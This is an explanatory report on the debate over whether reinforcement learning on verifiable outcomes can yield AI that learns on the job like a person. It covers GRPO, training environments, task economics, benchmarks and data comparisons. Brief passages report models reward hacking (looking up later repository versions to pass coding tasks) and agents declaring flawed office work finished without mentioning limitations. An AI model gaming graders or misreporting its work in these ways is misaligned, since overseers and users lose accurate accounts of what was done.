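# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes produce human-like learners? The debate over scaling it on top of large language models

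## Background: how language models are trained and what happens after release

AI companies improve their language models partly by having them attempt a very large number of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass tests or solving a maths problem with a known answer. Training then makes the successful ways of working more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They disagree about whether it can produce a system that learns like a new employee, who arrives knowing little about the firm, is corrected occasionally, and does the job well six months later. The answer affects when AI will be able to do most office work. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel started much of the argument. Following it requires knowing how companies train a model before release and how little changes inside the model afterwards.

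### From text to a released model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights.

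The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, the error at that position is

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The error is near zero when the model gives the true next token a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) credits this stage with language models' fluency and broad knowledge of the world.

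Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, a figure Patel cites in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). That is roughly 214 tokens per weight. For a fixed training budget, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model, according to an estimate in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Developers use far more, hundreds or even thousands of tokens per weight, because the extra training gives them a model that is cheaper to run once customers are using it.

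A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant, so companies add further stages of training. In a talk published by Snorkel AI as *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, described how these stages have multiplied. A few years ago, developers followed pretraining with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from people's preferences between answers. Since then they have added continued pretraining, mid-training and several rounds of reinforcement learning with different teachers, whose results they merge into one model, and Asawa calls the result "Frankenstein".

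People use "mid-training" in different senses. The term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), and it still has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower training. This phase uses less data than pretraining but more than the last stage, with a greater emphasis on code, mathematics and worked instructions. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as strengthening chosen abilities, such as coding, reasoning and handling long texts, without losing general ones. Patel uses the term more broadly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the essay at the centre of the dispute. He includes the whole effort to build skills in before release, including reinforcement learning in environments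 (simulated workplaces or problem sets, each with its own scoring check). From here on, this report uses the narrower sense and treats reinforcement learning as a separate stage.

When training ends, the company saves a copy of the weights and serves that copy to everyone. Nothing a customer does with the model changes it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and point out that it is older than language models. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing itself and then competed with its learning switched off, and AlphaGo did the same when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most language model providers release a new model every few months and leave the weights unchanged between releases.

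*Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the practice of leaving weights fixed after release to the expense and complexity of updating them continually. Another difficulty is that the same weights serve millions of people with different histories and preferences. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the weights contain no mechanism for telling those people apart. An adjustment that suited one firm would therefore apply to all the others.

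The best-known exception is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer keeps training it on which suggestions programmers accept. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that the tool came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. So a model can be trained during deployment. But Cursor Tab learns only one task, using data pooled from all its users, while an employee has to learn many things from one workplace.

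### Where later experience can go

If a model's weights stay fixed after release, anything it learns from then on must be stored outside them. One place is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents supplied, and the model's own notes and earlier steps. Models often do better at a task when the window contains examples or corrections. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

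The second place is external notes. Software can let a model act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Such a model, called an agent, can write to files or a database and read them back another day. The third place is the model's weights, which change if somebody restarts the training.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a distribution over possible actions that depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context $c$. Experience can therefore change what the model does only by changing $c$ or $\theta$. Notes on a disk can store experience, but they affect the model's behaviour only once software copies them into the context.

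A model can use text in its context immediately, without training, but the context window is limited, old and new material must share the space, and every extra token adds to the cost of running the model. The limit comes partly from computer memory. Patel says Llama 3 70B keeps 320 kilobytes of working data for each token of context, so a million tokens, which he equates to about an hour of video, would need about 320 gigabytes.

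External notes avoid that limit, but they contain only what somebody thought to write down. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) tested a system that turns the outcome of each piece of work, or the user's correction, into a short written rule and retrieves the relevant rules when a similar request comes in. Without stored rules, an agent that solves a hard request has to start over when the same request returns. Success rates rose over repeated trials for agents using the system, while an agent that had reference documents but no memory of its own work stayed level.

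Finally, a model's weights store what it has learned without taking up space in the context window. But updating them takes a lot of compute, and as Mirtaheri and colleagues note, an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at others.

### Six months at one firm

Suppose a small podcast company puts an agent to work on editing and promotion. This is close to an example from Patel, who reported in a June 2025 essay on timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build such tools for his show.

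On the first morning, the agent's weights encode a great deal about video and audiences in general but nothing about this company's habits. The agent also has the instructions, transcript and past episodes that the staff put in its context. Its early suggestions are poor, but they improve after someone rewrites one and pastes in the better version. Patel describes the same thing happening when he wrote essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad for about the first four paragraphs and became good once he had shown it what he wanted.

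When the session ends, the model's weights are the same as at the start, and the context is gone, including what the model had picked up about the company's taste. The finished clips and any notes remain. A long session can lose information even before it ends, because some tools make room in the context by replacing the history with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

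The next session starts with the same weights and reads the notes. After six months, those notes may be long and fairly good, covering the house style, the guests who need careful handling and the titles that flopped. The provider has probably replaced the model by then, but this matters less than one might expect because a different model can read the same files. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) contrasts this with replacing staff. A customer can start a software project with one company's agent and finish it with a rival's, losing nothing in the switch, whereas replacing an employee who has months of context on the organisation means training someone from scratch.

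A human editor hired on the same day can also read the notes, but remembers things that nobody wrote down too. Patel says his own editors became very good by noticing small details and thinking hard about what holds the audience, what excites him, and how to run their own workday better, without anyone designing exercises for them. He adds, in the June 2026 essay, that employees are commonly said not to earn their employer more than they cost until they have been in the job for six months or more. If that is right, workers gain much of what makes them valuable after they are hired.

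The agent can still learn at work. Asawa compares an agent with a data engineer on the first day of a job, who faces many tables without knowing how they connect. An agent that can still see its earlier questions and answers needs far fewer exploratory searches for the tenth question than for the first. One of the main disputes is over how much of six months' experience can be kept as text that a model rereads.

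### AGI, timelines and how the dispute arose

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ enough to change estimates of when it will arrive. This report follows Patel, who defines it as AI that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets this definition. He says his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A model could therefore meet Mollick's definition and still fall well short of Patel's.

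A person's timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some milestone on the way, will arrive. It is often stated as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. People with "short timelines" expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work within a few years. In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave 2028 for an AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and 2032 for one that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. In a reply beneath the essay, a writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave the end of 2028 for the second milestone. As of December 2025, Patel expected AGI in a decade or two.

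By December 2026 agents were very strong at work that can be clearly checked. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on everyday office work at the research group Epoch AI and found that the best models of October met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the employee standard.

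The dispute began with Patel's essay of 2 June 2025, which named the lack of continual learning (improving through experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities) as a major obstacle. The newsletter Interconnects published a rebuttal. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the heads of AI companies then took sides: Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. On 2 December 2025 Patel developed his complaint into an argument about reinforcement learning, in an essay that set the terms of the current debate. He returned to the subject in June 2026 with *The data black hole at the center of AI* and the essay on learning on the job, and in August with his predictions for what would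 follow a solution. In September he brought together the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

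## Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes: how it works and what it requires

Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes needs only a task and a way to score the result, whereas pretraining needs text that already contains the right answer. OpenAI's o1, trained on maths and coding problems, started the current wave of this training in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had trained the model, which gave other developers a method to copy. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Developers have since produced many variants, but GRPO is simple enough to show what this kind of training requires.

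### One training step

Suppose the task is to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. GRPO then works as follows.

1. The model makes $G$ separate attempts, or rollouts, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. Software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader gives each rollout a score $r_i$, for instance 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

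$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable.

Earlier algorithms trained a second network to predict how well the model would do on a task, and compared each attempt with that prediction. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need to train a second network.

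In full, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the new weights divided by the probability under the weights that produced the rollout. This ratio starts at 1. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing the ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ for a good rollout or below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, so a single batch can't change the model too much. The last term penalizes the model, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference copy.

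Say the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has one of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only 1 of the 8 had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones.

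Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a successful attempt began with a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Over many groups this mostly averages out, because pointless detours also occur in failures, but the averaging takes many attempts. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was.

### Why the model must sometimes succeed already

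If all 8 attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The advantages are also all zero if all 8 succeed.

If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 64 rollouts, that chance is about 6%, so roughly 94 groups in 100 are wasted. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73%.

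Buyers of training tasks use thresholds in this range. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a guide to the industry that Epoch AI published in early 2026. Several wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task with no successful attempts may be impossible. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

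Wasted groups are expensive. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimated that attempts would soon average half a million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for xAI's Grok 4, one group of 64 attempts costs $480. Using the task five times across experiments and training runs brings the total to $2,400. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks and would gain if buyers paid more for them, and they extrapolated the token count from attempts about a fifth as long. Still, if a group does cost $480, a model with a 1-in-1,000 success rate would use about $7,700 of compute, on average, to reach the first group it can learn from.

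So GRPO can make a model reliable at something it already does occasionally, but it can't learn from a task the model always fails. To get around this, developers can mix tasks of different difficulty, so that what a model learns on the ones it passes 5% of the time helps it solve others. They can also give partial credit, which separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Or they can first train the model to imitate good solutions, since imitation needs only one good example and no comparison between attempts. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, OpenAI carefully prepared the first solutions it used to train o1. With each of these methods, someone has to build the intermediate tasks, design a finer score or collect the examples.

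### Environments, graders and rubrics

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model and everything that determines their effects, such as files or the state of a simulated application. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In the bug-fixing case, the environment is a copy of a code repository at a particular moment, with an operating system and tools to work on it, and the grader is a set of tests. Other environments imitate commercial products. In a clone of Airbnb, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and in a clone of the Bloomberg terminal, to work out the growth rates of a list of companies. One clone of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one.

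Programs do much of the grading. They can run tests, compare a number with the known answer or inspect a saved spreadsheet, but they can't tell whether a memo is persuasive. For work like that, an expert writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, and another language model decides which criteria the attempt meets. These scores are "verifiable" only in a much looser sense, because they depend on how good the rubric is and how well the model applies it.

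*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests how well agents operate ordinary software, and its grading is carefully designed. Where a program could not grade the result, a model graded it using a yes-or-no checklist. The team accepted a checklist only after the model had correctly distinguished finished work from work with plausible mistakes. Model grading accounts for 11.53% of the total score. The team could rely on programs for the rest partly because it chose the tasks.

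A grader can also reward the wrong thing. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route will pass. In coding tasks, models have found the answer by looking up later versions of the same repository. Researchers call this reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality in a task and said a grader usually needs many rounds of repair. Even well-known test sets contain mistakes. The Chinese outlet 硅星人Pro (*AI 数据公司凶猛*, 2026) reported that a check of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, found substantial problems in 59.4% of them. OpenAI has stopped using the test. In training, faults like these would teach the model the wrong standard for good work.

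### Who builds the tasks, and what they cost

Patel's December 2025 essay describes "an entire supply chain" of companies that build environments for browsers and spreadsheets. This supply chain includes specialised startups and older firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. AI companies also build their own environments, partly to keep their priorities secret. Some work with the makers of the software their models will use, as Anthropic does with Benchling in biology. The businesses are also merging. Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reported one such purchase in July.

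The experts who write and grade tasks can earn a lot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that hiring experts is easier than managing them and checking their work as their numbers grow, which includes making sure that contractors aren't secretly using a language model to write the tasks.

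Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person quoted around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

Total spending is much harder to establish. The most frequently quoted figure comes from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic's actual spending is not public. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model companies, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. But those sales cover expert data and evaluation of all kinds, not just environments.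 Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the reports give no separate figure for environments.

Mercor's sales to model companies alone ran at about $1.1 billion a year, so the industry spends more than that on expert data and environments combined. The share spent on environments is unknown. This spending is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

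### Why a task must also be replayable

Until 2026, discussion of which jobs this training could work for focused mostly on whether a computer could check the result. Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, argued that this is only half of what matters, because a task must also be "grindable", or replayable. A developer must be able to restart it from the same state and run many attempts in parallel.

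Identical starting points matter in GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, and that comparison is informative only if the attempts faced the same situation. If one attempt at a negotiation met a generous counterpart and another met a stubborn one, the difference in their scores may be due mostly to the counterparts rather than the negotiating. Identical starting points remove most of that luck. Without them, it takes far more attempts for the luck to average out.

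Coding is close to ideal for reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes because a developer can copy a repository a thousand times, have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature, run the tests and delete the copies.

Web shopping is just as easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't, but it is hard to repeat. A thousand agents can't keep going through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Prices and stock also change between attempts. A developer can build a copy of the shop and reset it after each attempt, but Barber and Denain heard from a researcher at an AI company that many such copies are too buggy to be useful.

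A lawsuit usually ends in a clear result, but it may take years, and nobody can rerun it before the same judge with a different opening argument. A developer can instead train a model on parts of the work, such as drafting a motion, using a rubric written by experienced lawyers. The model then learns what lawyers think wins cases, and only real cases can show whether they are right.

Election results may be the most thoroughly checked outcomes of all, since officials count the votes. But a campaign makes thousands of decisions and gets only one result, and its opponents respond to what it does. Patel asks what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. A model can read about past campaigns, but they can't show how voters would have reacted to a different speech.

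Founding a company combines all these difficulties, and the score is uncertain for years. A firm that loses money in its third year may be failing or investing sensibly. Erdil and colleagues expected future training tasks to include running mock online businesses. Those could be replayed, and they might teach bookkeeping and stock control well. But the simulated customers would want only what the designer had thought of, and much of a founder's job is discovering what real customers want.

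The newsletter Interconnects had raised a related worry in 2025 that developers can arrange fewer repeated or parallel attempts as problems get harder. It also described how companies seem to handle long tasks. Interconnects took OpenAI's account of Deep Research, an agent that spends a long time compiling a report, to suggest that training had improved individual steps, such as searching and using tools, and that prompting then combined them. If so, developers don't need to replay the whole task as long as they can replay its parts. AI companies are betting that skills practised this way will carry over to work that nobody can replay.

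A huge volume of attempts can substitute for replay. Cursor Tab, the editing tool that keeps training after release, never runs in exactly the same situation twice, but it has an enormous number of requests to learn from, and most of the feedback arrives almost immediately. Lawsuits, elections and new companies offer neither replay nor that kind of volume.

### Whether computer use still supports the argument

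Patel's evidence was computer use, in which an agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The results are easy to check, but in June 2026 he saw much slower progress there than in coding and mathematics. He partly blamed the lack of replay but acknowledged other possible causes, such as the shortage of good visual material in pretraining.

The scores at the time supported him on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 83.5% of an older test, OSWorld-Verified, but the original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of 1.6 hours, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. A typical task is an expense claim that requires the agent to find receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, and deal with a message that arrives halfway through.

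Newer models do far better. The table combines the original result with scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and from Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results. Partial credit counts the checkpoints an agent reached, even if it did not finish the task.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, original test |
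| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel's run, as listed by Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run with modified tasks and grading, as listed by Steel.dev |

The two rows for Opus 5 differ by 13 points on full completion, so the exact ranking means little. But within months, the best models went from finishing about a fifth of these tasks to finishing between a third and a half.

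Results on Agents' Last Exam support the same conclusion. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, carried out in real software. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures that Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

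Shorter office tasks now barely separate the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents could see only as screenshots. Three models scored 98%. The testers had planned to publish a benchmark but gave up because they couldn't find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough. The agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation.

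So Patel's example no longer reflects the pace of progress. Short computer tasks are close to solved, and performance on long ones is improving quickly. His explanation has held up better. He wrote in the same essay that computer use would improve a great deal once AI could build faithful copies of common applications, which would make the tasks replayable. *OSWorld 2.0* takes this approach to testing, using 31 purpose-built websites, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout, block bots and can't be reset.

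That doesn't show that copies caused the improvement. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's gains to pretraining, reinforcement learning and "targeted training for professional environments", and has not published how much each contributed. Better vision or general reasoning could account for a large share of the gains.

The speed of the change also shows that a task that can't be replayed today may be replayable once someone builds a good enough simulator. Online shops and email programs suit simulation because they are software, and a developer can compare the copy with the original screen by screen. For a jury or an electorate, a developer would have to simulate how people respond to arguments they have never heard, with very few real outcomes to check the simulation against.

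## What makes a learner human-like, and how much more data models need

Better simulators would let AI companies train models on more kinds of work before release. Patel objects that people don't need this kind of training. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked for an AI that could learn from "semantic feedback" (such as a colleague's comments rather than a score) or from experience it directs itself, and then generalise as a person does. These are several different abilities, and a system could have some without the others.

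### Four abilities

A human-like learner can do all of these about as well as a person:

- Learn from few examples. This is sample efficiency: how little data or practice it takes to reach a given level of skill.
- Judge its own results, noticing whether a piece of work went well when nobody supplies a score.
- Keep what it has learned for months, without losing older skills.
- Apply what it has learned in settings unlike the ones it practised in.

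The boundaries between these abilities are rough. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) treats even sample efficiency as a crude label for a mix of abilities. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, work out the rule of a visual puzzle from two examples, and find the trick needed to complete a proof. Nobody knows whether these are the same skill.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes mostly relies on a grader instead of the learner's own judgement. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked how a teenager learning to drive can improve with no teacher scoring each turn. Sutskever answered that the teenager already has a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. GRPO scores only finished attempts and has no such estimate.

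Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of this judgement into our emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his feelings after brain damage but was still articulate and could solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Still, Sutskever thinks training can achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He sees the fundamental problem as models generalising much worse than people.

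Replying to Patel's timelines essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. He thinks current models learn less from each adjustment than people do, and that their self-assessments are less robust. Weak self-assessment can lead to reward hacking, because a model that grades itself generously will learn to produce work that earns high grades without being good. Greenblatt considers both differences a matter of degree and says AI is improving on both. If he is right, ordinary progress might be enough to produce a human-like learner. Sutskever thinks human learning points to a machine learning principle that he has ideas about but won't discuss publicly.

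### Slides, saxophones and robots

Patel's examples don't all require the same abilities. One comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning, so "we could easily train for that".

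The researcher was probably right about the classifier, but somebody would have to collect and label the images, then train and check the model, all for one small part of one person's job. The model might also fail in a lab that prepares its slides differently. A new technician needs a colleague to point out some examples. The case mainly tests learning from few examples and applying the lesson when the slides change. It hardly tests self-judgement, since the colleague can correct mistakes.

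The saxophone example is about what a learner retains between attempts. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No pupil would learn this way, however good the notes became. The child needs to hear that a note is wrong, which is self-judgement, and to retain a skill that is hard to put into words.

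But playing the saxophone, Patel's example, is unusually hard to teach in writing, because much of what a saxophonist learns is control of the lips, breath and fingers. More of what people learn in office work can be found in text, and Patel himself makes an exception for software engineering. His example shows that written notes can't convey every skill, but it doesn't show how much of an editor's or accountant's experience they would leave out.

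In robotics, Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, and then do useful work with it. So the hardware is already good enough for that work, but it lacks a controller that learns as fast as the person. Developers instead send people into a thousand different homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Patel says they have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, which still isn't enough for complex, open-ended tasks. A remote operator needs all of the abilities except long retention. The operator must learn from a few hours of practice, see when a cup is slipping, and be able to use the skill in the next kitchen. But people also bring a lifetime of handling objects to the controls, so the hours of practice understate how much they had to learn.

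### Counting the data

Patel compares the language people take in with the text used to train models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words}.$$

He rounds this to 200 million tokens. Many words take more than one token, so 280 million might be closer, but this barely affects the comparison. The rate is plausible, if a little high. It implies about 150 million words by age 13, compared with the 100 million assumed in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text.

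Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. His figure of "close to a million fold" is therefore near the top of his range. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 times a person's total.

The person and the model don't end up with the same knowledge, though. A model can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do. Sutskever thinks a 15-year-old knows far less but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. Second Thoughts also suggests that models may store facts in a shallower form, which takes less room but makes the facts harder to use in new ways. That could explain why GPT-4 remembers many more facts than a person, even though it reportedly has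 1.8 trillion weights and the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Either way, some of the extra text goes toward breadth, but nobody has worked out how much.

Driving is a cleaner comparison because both learners are learning the same skill. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Second Thoughts says Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. That is at least 100,000 times as much practice, measured by hours on the road.

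Patel anticipates the reply that the teenager has also had 16 years to learn how objects move. He says that even counting those years, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so a few million hours of driving is only tens of times as much. Tesla's mileage fits his estimate better. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is over 300 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. But Tesla may not have trained on all of those miles.

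Self-driving cars are also limited because the network that steers has to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many connections. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level, so limited memory may be part of the reason cars need more data than people to learn to drive.

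### Evolution and the senses

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked Amodei why a system that learns much as people do would need so much training. Amodei agreed that models are less sample-efficient than people but guessed that this probably doesn't matter. A model starts as random weights, he said, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime.

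Patel answers that the genome is too small for evolution to have encoded anything like a trained network in it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome would take about 750 megabytes if stored efficiently, since each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and needs two bits. Llama 3 70B takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

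Evolution could have handed down a good design for learning. Patel suggests that it found the brain's equivalent of hyperparameters, the settings that control how learning proceeds, and of loss functions, which define what the learning tries to improve. This concedes a lot to the evolution objection, because a few hundred megabytes of well-chosen design might be why people learn from so little data. But current models would still lack that design, so the objection explains why they need more data than people do but doesn't remove the need.

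Sutskever suggests that people may have inherited a great deal of help with seeing, hearing and moving, because our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks this could explain why a teenager learns to drive so quickly and why it is hard to build robots that match human hands. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, yet people learn them well, which he takes as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period". On this reasoning, the driving and robot examples are weaker evidence about office work than they seem, and a student's progress in algebra is better evidence.

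Another objection is that Patel's 200 million tokens leave out almost everything a child sees, hears and touches. He estimates that including it would bring the total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, Llama 3 was trained on only 150 times as much data as a person receives. Measured in bits, a child receives more data than a language model. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements in guinea pigs, that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before turning 12, which gives a total of $2 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bits of information each, contain about a twelfth of that.

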